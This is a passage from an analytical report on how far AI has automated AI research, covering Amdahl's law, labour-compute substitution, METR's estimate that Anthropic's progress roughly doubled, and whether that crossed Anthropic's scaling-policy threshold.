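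Apollo's researchers prefer a coarser division into three functions: doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions. They find that the first has been almost entirely handed over to AI and the third is the least automated, with people still setting the broad direction and approving the most consequential steps. The division is useful because Epoch AI's scale assumes human review at level 4, and AI is taking over review too. Each week Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' activity, and people read about 50 of them. The monitors look for dangerous behaviour, so these figures are little evidence of how closely researchers check the quality of the work, but they do show that "a person supervises" can mean very different amounts of supervision.

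Pistillo and colleagues also take the 26% as a sign that companies are increasingly handing over high-level decisions, such as whether a model is safe to release. The figure doesn't support that, because an AI can lead a quarter of the work without leading any of the important decisions, and at level 4 a person still approves the output. Anthropic would have to publish the ratings for "Decide" separately to show whether the claim is right.

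The opposite mistake is to treat a project as automated because each of its tasks is. If a project has ten steps in a row, and an agent succeeds at each 79% of the time, it will get through all ten without a failure less than 10% of the time. An agent that notices and repairs its own errors will do much better, but its ability to do that again depends on how easy its work is to check. Someone also has to decide what the ten steps are, and a list of tasks can easily leave that work out.

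Lists are also limited because they describe how people do research. Epoch AI's own example is the memo that summarises a project's main findings. Human researchers need such memos, but AI systems might share what they know in some other way, so they might not need to write good ones. AI might also make progress by a route that no human team would choose. Greenblatt imagines systems no better than those of early 2026 at most things but a trillion times cheaper and faster at easily checked software tasks. He thinks research would then accelerate massively, probably through a mechanism very different from today's, such as running enormous numbers of tiny experiments. In this deliberately extreme example, a list based on today's workflow would still show humans doing most of the tasks.

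The list of tasks can also change over time. Imagine 100 equal tasks, of which AI leads 26. Cheap agents then make it worth doing 50 small tasks that nobody bothered with before, and AI leads all of those too. The share that AI leads rises to 51%, although people are still doing the same 74 tasks. Keeping the list fixed would avoid this, but the list would then describe the job less accurately each year.

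Even a complete list of tasks would need weights, and the obvious choices produce very different results. In August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human labour, so agents were doing about three-quarters of the work by running time, though hardly any of the high-level planning. Owen's interviews had found that setting direction takes few hours but matters greatly to the outcome, so weighting by hours would understate what people still contribute. Weighting by importance would be better, but nobody can measure how much each task contributes to a finished model.

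The share of tasks automated doesn't measure the share of progress automated, and OpenAI warns that the pace of research probably won't keep up with its measures of activity. Its researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any other month since it began counting in January 2025, but the company had also acquired many more chips. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, from the research organisation GovAI, proposes collecting other evidence, including how researchers divide their time and how much of a company's research spending goes on capital. Records of researchers' time would be particularly useful alongside an index like Anthropic's. If Claude's share kept rising while people spent more of the week choosing experiments, Anthropic would know that choosing experiments was the task to watch.

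## Whether the tasks AI cannot yet do hold back the rest

By Anthropic's own count, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research in August 2026, and people led the rest. If research can go only as fast as its slowest task, it will speed up only a little until AI can do nearly everything, so a single date for full automation would describe the change fairly well. But if a company can shift its work towards what AI does well, much of the speedup could come long before that date.

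### Amdahl's law

The argument that the slowest task limits overall progress rests on Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much faster a program will run if one part of it is sped up. Suppose the data filter takes 100 hours of staff time, with 90 hours of coding, testing and debugging and 10 hours of deciding what to try and what the results mean. If AI makes the coding, testing and debugging ten times as fast, that work takes 9 hours. The decisions still take 10, so the project takes 19 hours and the team works about 5.3 times as fast.

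In general, if a share s of the work goes k times as fast, that part takes s/k of the original time and the rest still takes 1 − s. The speedup is the old time divided by the new one:

speedup = 1 / [(1 − s) + s/k]

As k grows, s/k shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches 1 / (1 − s).

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Speedup if AI is ten times as fast | Limit if AI is extremely fast |
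|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 | 1.35 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

The right-hand column supports treating the automation of AI research as a single date. Automating half the work only doubles the pace, going from 90% to 99% raises the maximum speedup from 10 to 100, and automating the last 1% removes the limit. The middle column gives that view much less support. If AI is only ten times as fast as people, automating the last 1% raises the speedup from 9.2 to 10, which hardly anyone would notice.

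The first row seems to conflict with other evidence from Anthropic. Speeding up 26% of the work can make the whole at most 1.35 times as fast, yet Kwa estimated that coding agents had multiplied the labour of the company's researchers by about 2.5 even before August. Both figures can be right, because AI also helps with work that people still lead. If the 26% took no time and the other 74% went twice as fast, the researchers would be 2.7 times as productive. So a forecaster who puts the share of tasks that AI leads into the formula will underestimate the speedup.

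### When the mix of work changes

Amdahl's law describes a fixed job, so it applies to the data filter team only if they spend the hours they save on more projects with the same mix of tasks. But once testing a filter takes almost none of their time, they can replace some of their own judgement with code, by trying twenty versions instead of spending a week deciding which three to test.

Anthropic's code output is a rough check on whether this happens. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Even if coding became instant, they could finish only twice as many projects, so they would write only twice as much code. Kwa points out that such a strict bottleneck is hard to reconcile with the eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output. Either researchers now use far more code in each project, or much of the new code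 is worth little. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with his modelling. The rise is good evidence that the ratio of code to other work has changed, but much weaker evidence of how well the extra code replaces other work.

The work left to people can also grow. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, and human code review had become a bottleneck, which the company calls a signature of Amdahl's law. Amdahl's law treats the remaining work as fixed, but review grows with the amount of code. An engineer who used to spend five hours a week reviewing code would need forty hours to read eight times as much with the same care.

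Anthropic responded by having Claude check every proposed change before it goes in. In a retrospective analysis, the company found that these checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. Anthropic's engineers had missed all of these bugs, so Claude clearly adds something to human review. The analysis doesn't show whether Claude could replace human review, because it didn't count the bugs that people catch and Claude would miss. The bottleneck has eased, but nobody outside the company can tell by how much.

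Anthropic argues that progress would keep compounding even if Claude never developed good research taste. People would spend most of their time setting direction, which the company estimates is a single-digit percentage of the work, and Claude would do the rest. If direction took 5% of the hours, Amdahl's law would allow a twentyfold speedup, provided people's decisions didn't get worse when they made them all day. But Anthropic also says that large-scale progress depends mostly on the tools and resources that determine how many experiments a company can run and how quickly. If so, the bottleneck shifts from human judgement towards chips.

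### Substitution between labour and experiment compute

People's work stops being a bottleneck once AI can do it, but a shortage of chips remains. The single-date view therefore depends heavily on which of the two limits research more. If the last human tasks are the main limit, full automation brings a large jump in the pace of research, but if the main limit is chips for experiments, the pace may barely change on the day AI takes over the final task.

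The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company minimising its costs will use about σ% more compute per researcher. When σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and adding labour can keep raising output on the same chips. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed supply of chips eventually caps output however much labour is added.

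Whitfill and Wu combine research labour (L) and experiment compute (K) into a single quantity of research effort (F):

F = [γ × K^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here γ is the weight on compute. At σ = 1 the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1 − γ), which gives the square-root rule when the two inputs matter equally. At σ = 0.5, with compute held at 1, it reduces to:

F = 1 / [γ + (1 − γ)/L]

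This is Amdahl's law, with labour's weight in place of s and the increase in labour in place of k. Amdahl's law therefore corresponds to one value of σ, and people who disagree about bottlenecks can be described as choosing different values. The table shows how much research effort rises when labour grows, compute stays fixed and the two inputs have equal weight.

| Elasticity (σ) | 4 times the labour | 10 times | 1,000 times | Ceiling |
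|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (Amdahl's law) | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 (square-root rule) | 2.0 | 3.2 | 32 | None |
| 2 | 2.25 | 4.3 | 266 | None |

The top and bottom rows differ by less than a factor of two with four times the labour, but by more than a factor of a hundred with a thousand times the labour. The labour speedups companies reported in 2026 are nearer the left of the table, so they provide little evidence about σ, even though forecasts of an intelligence explosion depend heavily on it. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1, an explosion on a fixed supply of chips would require software improvements to become easier to find as software gets better. They consider this implausible, because a human staff of constant size could then have caused an explosion without AI.

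The estimate of σ uses 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Over the period, computing power became far cheaper and researchers became more expensive, so changes in companies' mix of the two should show how easily one replaces the other. The first version of the model uses raw computing power as the input. As the price of compute fell, companies increased their compute per employee so much that the estimate of σ was 2.58, which means labour and compute are strong substitutes.

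The second version counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its leading models. Those models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though chips got cheaper. Companies kept paying for them, and the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

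The two versions differ on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If a data filter that helps a small model reliably helps a large one too, cheaper chips let researchers run a larger number of useful tests, and the first version is closer to the truth. If results often vanish at larger scale, the tests have to grow with the models. In Whitfill and Wu's example, researchers can extrapolate from experiments a thousandth of full size, so they can run a thousand times as many with the same compute. A constant advantage like this would leave σ unchanged. But if AI systems became steadily better at extrapolating, their labour would have much the same effect as a growing supply of chips.

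The data are too weak to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is also insecure, since it fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices another way. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of the line between substitutes and complements, though too close to the line to be sure. Both researchers later contributed to Cunningham and colleagues' paper on self-improvement, which still calls these findings inconclusive.

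### The Amdahl objection to *AI 2027*

The best-known dispute over bottlenecks is about the speedups in the *AI 2027* forecasts. Newman (2025) points out in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* that the forecasts fit well over a century of human work into a few years, with AI eventually making research 2,000 times as fast. Amdahl's law allows a 25-fold speedup only if at most 4% of the work still goes at human speed, and a 2,000-fold speedup only if at most 0.05% does.

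Newman doubts that AI would speed up the work so completely. Besides running experiments, AI companies have to collect and clean data, design evaluations, manage training runs and test for safety. He expects new kinds of work to appear as models become more complex. Some of this work will be harder to automate than the rest. He says Amdahl's law often starts to matter when engineers try to make a system just twice as fast.

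*AI 2027* had anticipated the objection. If carrying out experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI can't shorten it at all, then by Amdahl's law, saving time elsewhere can at most double the team's pace. But if AI chooses experiments that are three times as valuable, the same hours of work produce three times the progress. Newman accepts that better choices can make up for some slow work, but he replies that research has many more parts than these two, and that choosing experiments well is an advanced skill that AI will probably gain long after it can carry them out.

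Ryan Greenblatt gave a different answer in the discussion below the post, arguing that the milestones already take the bottleneck into account. Because a superhuman AI researcher has to do the whole job, its weakest skill determines when it arrives. An AI that was excellent at most of the job but very bad at choosing experiments would not qualify.

In an example from the same discussion, AI research consists of 200 activities, and AI barely helps with ten of them, which together make up 1% of the work. Amdahl's law then limits the overall speedup to 100 times. But under the 2025 definition, each copy of a superhuman AI researcher works thirty times as fast as a person. Even if it were no better than people at those ten activities, it would finish them in a thirtieth of the time, which raises the limit to 3,000 times.

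Newman agreed that his argument depended mostly on a misunderstanding of the milestones, and the disagreement moved to how long it would take to reach them. Greenblatt thinks a superhuman AI researcher would probably have to compete with the best human experts at nearly everything except vision. Building such a system could take people much longer than the one and a half to ten years that the forecast allows for the step from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher. The bottleneck still affects the forecast, but by making the date later instead of making the speedup smaller.

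This reply therefore defends the speedups well but the dates poorly. It also became weaker when the AI Futures Project dropped the thirtyfold speed from its definition, because we can no longer assume that a superhuman AI researcher will do its weakest tasks that quickly.

The reply also doesn't deal with chips, as Greenblatt emphasised. He asked Newman to imagine vast numbers of copies of the thousand best mathematicians, all thinking a thousand times faster. Mathematics also involves many different activities, but he expected it to advance more than a thousand times as fast. On this argument, the variety of tasks can't hold back workers who can do all of them, so an objection to very large speedups in AI research has to rest on the compute that experiments need.

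Greenblatt thinks much better taste and flawless implementation could make the same amount of compute for experiments more than a hundred times as useful. He guesses the median employee of an AI company is ten times worse at using compute than the best one. An AI that surpassed the best employee by twice that gap on a logarithmic scale would be a hundred times better than that employee. He concedes the extrapolation looks aggressive, and it goes far beyond the range of ability anyone has observed.

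### Evidence that could separate the two sides

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), which Newman and Greenblatt co-wrote, reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025. It found that participants often talked past each other because they pictured automation differently. In one picture, AI takes over more and more of the work, overcoming each bottleneck as it appears, until progress becomes explosive. In the second, automation spreads just as widely, but research yields too little for the gains to keep compounding. In the third, people still do the tasks that AI can't, and those tasks limit the overall pace, as in Amdahl's law. In the fourth, the "expanding pie", progress keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

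The participants broadly agreed that an explosion was possible and that governments and companies should prepare for one. They disagreed on whether progress was more likely to accelerate or level off, and thought new evidence might not settle the question. In 2025, for instance, AI systems struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while people who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools. A rising share of automated tasks is just as ambiguous, because AI may have taken the tasks that are easiest to specify and check, and progress may stall on the rest.

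Faster progress now doesn't show whether the tasks AI cannot yet do will hold back the rest later. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of the process until another part holds it back. Suppose training a model involves two steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can make only one of them more efficient. The compute needed falls quickly at first, but it can never fall below half its original level. Some improvements also have a fixed limit. A program that already uses 50% of its chips' capacity can at most double that share. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. That is evidence against an imminent slowdown, but a growth spurt could look the same until shortly before it ended.

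To detect bottlenecks in people's work, Newman proposed tracking how widely AI helps. If AI gives at least modest help with a growing range of tasks and needs less supervision, the hard tasks are probably not holding back the rest. Strong help that stays confined to the same few tasks would suggest that they are. By this test, the evidence from 2026 favours the faster view, since AI was doing at least large chunks of more than 90% of the work at Anthropic. It is harder to rule out an expanding pie, in which researchers keep having to take on new kinds of work that are hard to automate. Toner and colleagues suggest checking whether this is happening.

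Research spending could help show whether labour can substitute for experiments, which need chips. If it can, a company should devote a growing share of its research budget to labour (staff and the cost of running agents) as AI makes labour cheaper. If labour and experiments are complements, that share should shrink. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research compute used for running coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. This is consistent with labour substituting easily for experiments, but the share may have started out tiny, and some of the agents may have replaced human hours instead.

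An experiment would give a more direct answer. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies randomly assign different amounts of labour and experiment compute to teams, perhaps using AI agents as the extra labour to keep costs down. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. But doubling is probably too small a change to reveal σ. With equal weights on labour and compute, twice the labour raises research effort by 33% if σ is 0.5, by 41% if it is 1 and by 46% if it is 2, and few managers could tell those apart.

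The differences would be much clearer if a company gave some teams ten times their usual labour with no extra experiment compute, and gave others ten times the compute with no extra labour. If the first group made three or four times as much progress as before, extra labour would be compensating for the shortage of chips. If its progress less than doubled while the second group advanced much faster, experiments would be the constraint. If the extra labour came from agents and neither group gained much, both would most likely be waiting for work that only people could do.

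## How much AI research has sped up, and whether a threshold has been crossed

Estimates of how much AI had multiplied the labour of Anthropic's researchers in 2026 ranged from about 2.5 in the spring to 12 in the autumn. The pace of progress is easier to measure than the labour behind it, because a company can compare its newest models with its older ones on the same tests. METR made this comparison at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. Its assessment is the best evidence so far of how much AI research has sped up, and it became the main evidence in a dispute over whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold it had set for itself.

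### What METR found at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the evaluators saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try those models.

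Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The published part of their case rests on Anthropic's internal capabilities index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other ways of doing the analysis gave different answers.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to the earlier rate |
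|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, using the redacted evidence too | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Much of the wider range comes from assumptions about how difficult the index's tasks are, which determine how much improvement one point represents. The recent trend on METR's chart is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15. If a point near the top of the scale represented only 60% as much improvement as a point lower down, the real acceleration would be a factor of about 1.1. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so the scores alone aren't enough to choose between them. METR suggested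 that the drop to 1.4 occurred either because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. One researcher it interviewed said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, though researchers saw "signs of life".

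The estimate of how much AI alone speeds up progress depends on the guess that it accounts for 80% of the doubling. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI supplies 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is the figure the AI Futures Project used when it moved its forecasts earlier. If Tadepalli is right that growth in experiment compute reduces AI's share to less than half, the figure is less than 1.45.

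Readers can't check the 80%, because Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything non-public, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. This included estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers therefore can't see the analysis behind METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration in the next year. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

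The redacted evidence would probably not have settled the matter either. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain. METR also disclosed that Anthropic dropped a planned check on its split of compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion. One member of the METR team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR noted that it could lose future access to companies by criticising redactions.

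The overall judgement of "about twice" deserves somewhat more weight than the index alone, because the people who made it had seen much more than the index. Outsiders have no comparable reason to trust the 80%, which METR itself called substantially uncertain.

### A second acceleration or a late first one

The Anthropic trend could have steepened for a reason that has little to do with AI doing research. In November 2026, a pseudonymous writer pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread of short posts on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI's models had gone through a very similar change. Their scores on Epoch AI's index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of increase also roughly doubled.

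Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 acceleration, because the agents of the time were too weak. If reinforcement learning for reasoning caused it, the same method could have taken full effect at Anthropic a year or more later. Each company has sped up once, and whichever was moving faster set the pace for the industry's best models. The writer adds that progress in those models has not doubled in speed twice, which would have made it four times as fast as the original trend.

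METR's finding on training compute doesn't rule this out, since a better training method can speed up progress without faster growth in total compute. It is also consistent with METR's account, which gives factors other than AI a large role in late 2025. The two explanations differ on why progress was still fast in October 2026, and METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted. If AI assistance is the main cause, OpenAI should speed up a second time, because its researchers also hand a lot of work to agents. An assessment of OpenAI like the one at Anthropic would therefore be a good test.

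Growth in the combined revenue of several companies can also speed up when no single company's growth has. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found that the combined revenue of the leading companies he tracked grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it.

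Progress may instead have jumped once, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, with no lasting change in pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), grants that the public models alone could be interpreted this way. He thinks the unreleased models rule it out, because their scores stay on the steeper line. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had a Claude model redraw METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before also fitted quite well. If so, progress has still accelerated, but by less than METR's headline suggests.

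These few data points can fit several explanations because a change of pace takes time to show. On the figures above, a company that had just gone from 15 points a year to 29 would be only about 3.5 points ahead of its old trend after three months, and a single unusually good model could account for that. Two versions of what seems to be the same model differ by at least 1.6 points in dprkay's reading of the chart. After a year, the company would be 14 points ahead, and the change would be hard to miss.

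Irregular releases make the problem worse. To address this, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fits eight growth curves to four versions of the data, one of which fills in the days between record-setting models with a straight line. Without that correction, a company can appear to be improving faster just because it releases models more often. METR used a related method at Anthropic, dating models by when most employees could use them, which put released and unreleased models on one timeline.

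Published estimates of Anthropic's acceleration, as listed by Mowshowitz, rose through the autumn. The documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a factor of at least 1.5 in September, the documentation for a later Haiku model gave about 1.7, and the November estimate was 1.9. Some of the rise came from adding unreleased models to the same calculation. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a well-informed forecaster, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

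### Why staff report more than trials find

Anthropic's employees report much larger speedups than its benchmark scores suggest. In informal polls in October 2026, they said on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about twelve times as fast at their work. The average in a staff survey that April was four times. Employees voted in the October polls with emoji reactions on Slack, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

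Some of the difference is legitimate, because overall progress speeds up by less than labour does. But there are several reasons to expect such answers to be too high. People who like the tools are more likely to vote, and voters can see how their colleagues have already voted. A few enthusiasts can also raise the average considerably. If nine people answer 4 and a tenth answers 84, the average is 12, three times what the other nine reported.

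People are also poor judges of how much time AI saves them, as METR found in a 2025 trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each of 246 real tasks from projects the developers knew well. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and believed afterwards that it had cut it by 20%, but tasks with AI took 19% longer. The slowdown itself is out of date, since the tools were from early 2025, but the gap between the developers' estimates and the measured times is still a reason to doubt surveys.

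METR repeated the trial with newer tools and discusses the results in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). With AI, developers from the first trial finished tasks in about 18% less time, and newly recruited developers in about 4% less. These correspond to speedup factors of 1.22 and 1.04, and both intervals included no effect. METR thought the true speedup was probably higher, for reasons that apply to almost any trial of this kind.

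Many developers stayed out of the trial because they no longer wanted to work without AI. Others joined but held back the tasks on which they most wanted its help, so the trial left out the people and tasks for which AI made the biggest difference.

Agents that work in parallel also make time harder to measure. If a developer spends an hour moving between three agents on three tasks, and records an hour for each task, she logs three hours of work when she spent one. Trials that compare the same task with and without AI also leave out projects that nobody would have started without it, and surveys tend to exaggerate the speedup on those projects.

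The trials and the surveys therefore err in opposite directions, but the true speedup could be almost anywhere between their estimates. They also covered different people, and open-source developers working on familiar code with public tools in 2025 are a poor guide to Anthropic's researchers, who in October 2026 had unreleased models and plenty of computing power to run them.

Better questions would make surveys more useful with little extra effort. Redwood Research asked Anthropic to publish the wording of its April question, how long people spent answering it, and how much weight the company gave the result. It also suggested that senior figures such as Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, give their own estimates of a precisely defined speedup. A considered answer from someone who sees the whole research programme would probably be more informative than many emoji responses.

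### Tests that stop working as AI improves

Benchmarks avoid the problems of self-report, but AI systems are outgrowing them. In August 2026, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's report, describes Anthropic as noticeably less confident in that rating because its best tests of research ability had saturated. When every new model gets nearly full marks on a test, the test can no longer show how much better each model is than the last.

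METR had the same difficulty with its measure of task length, which depends on timing people on the tasks it gives to models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update on public models, included tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. Timing three people on a six-month project would mean paying for a year and a half of expert labour and waiting six months for the result, so METR has to estimate the human times for the longest tasks.

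The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking 30 minutes. Beyond half an hour, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. An AI system that improved at a constant rate would have seemed to advance quickly up to 30-minute tasks and then slow down.

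Longer tests of the same kind would still leave out judgement, so METR added open-ended tasks. In one, AI systems designed new evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers found none of them useful. In another, AI systems rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These tasks are closer to the parts of research that Anthropic's staff still do themselves. They are also hard to grade, because an expert has to read each answer and experts can disagree.

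The claim that research is going twice as fast depends heavily on how far gains on well-specified tasks carry over to real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared forecasts from benchmarks with what OpenAI and Google reported about their own researchers' use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the task length forecast from benchmarks was 33 times what AI managed inside OpenAI and 41 times what it managed inside Google.

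A constant gap would not affect an estimate of acceleration, because it would cancel out when comparing one year with the next. But Naam also finds that the gap grew between June and October, since the length of task AI could handle at OpenAI rose much more slowly than the benchmarks implied. If the same is true at Anthropic, its models' usefulness for real research has sped up by a factor of less than 1.9. Researchers may have been delegating harder tasks, which would weaken the comparison, but it is still a good reason to keep METR's qualification about well-specified tasks. Press summaries often dropped that qualification. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), for example, said simply that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

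### One threshold through 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures the company will take as its models improve, is a good test of whether anyone can tell when a threshold has been crossed. In Cotra's paraphrase of the version in force since July 2026, the threshold for dramatic acceleration is a doubling of overall progress that Anthropic observes or expects and that is plausibly due to AI. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

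The dispute began before that version existed. In February, Anthropic's first risk report argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or any weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. In a May review, METR wrote that the evidence did not adequately support this. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's broader objection was that Anthropic had treated full automation as the event to watch for, and so missed the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially before then.

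METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for different reasons. Its own tests had found Opus 4.6 incapable of research in key fields, and in the months since the model's release, nobody had publicly reported it automating any of those fields. METR could cite the second reason only because its review came out so late. That kind of evidence is little help to anyone deciding whether to deploy a new model.

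Anthropic's next risk report, published on 14 August, described a significant speedup from AI that fell short of a doubling. METR also read a private version, which was less definite, according to Brinsa. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under 2x. Anthropic thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using numbers in the private report, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a 1.97x speedup.

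The public statement described the estimate accurately, since 1.97 is below 2. But the uncertainty is far larger than the 0.03 difference, and METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. Someone who read only the public version would reasonably have concluded that the threshold was still some way off. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the November assessment, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July had been low. It also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

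In the first days of November, Anthropic told investors in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment on the 5th, and the next day Cotra wrote that, from her reading of the assessment and the policy, Anthropic had already met it. On the 10th, Anthropic stated in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and said it was not relying on what it had observed from current ones.

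Anthropic and Cotra agreed that the threshold had been crossed but gave different reasons. Whether observation alone shows that Anthropic had crossed it depends on three details of the wording.

The policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much, whereas METR compared the past year with the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025. METR warns that Anthropic may have been unusually slow in that period. If the company's best earlier rate was 20% higher than the average, METR's ratio of 1.9 falls to about 1.6. But AI was already helping researchers somewhat in 2025, so the rate without it would have been lower and the ratio higher.

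Another question is how much of the doubling AI has to cause. For Cotra, it is enough that AI is plausibly the main cause. A stricter reading requires AI to double the pace by itself. If AI accounts for 80% of the speedup, as METR guesses, total progress would then have to be 2.25 times as fast as before. That is above METR's best estimate but well inside its interval.

The last is "overall capabilities progress". METR measured well-specified tasks, and AI may be improving more slowly at open-ended ones. The evidence is thinnest on this point because hardly anyone has measured progress on open-ended work for long enough to compare the current rate with an earlier one.

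It is more likely than not that progress on well-specified tasks had about doubled by October, but quite uncertain whether that satisfied the policy as written. This uncertainty mattered less in practice because the policy used the word "expects", so Anthropic could declare the threshold met without resolving it. That is sensible for an early warning, since waiting for a year of clear data would defeat the purpose. But it also makes the decision depend on the company's internal forecasts, which are among the things it redacted.

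### Lines that outsiders could check

Other companies define their thresholds differently. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets a "High" level at which AI helps as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024. Its "Critical" level requires either a superhuman research scientist or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI's example is making the step from o1 to o3 in four weeks. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (revised September 2025) has one level for AI that has substantially accelerated progress compared with historical rates, and another for AI that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a similar cost.

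A company in Anthropic's position in October 2026 would have been at or near Anthropic's threshold, very probably past OpenAI's "High" level, and less than halfway to the fivefold pace in OpenAI's "Critical" level. It might also have passed Google DeepMind's first level, depending on what counts as substantial. OpenAI's "High" level concerns labour, while Anthropic's threshold concerns overall progress, so two companies with the same AI could truthfully report different results. A regulator would need a single definition to compare them.

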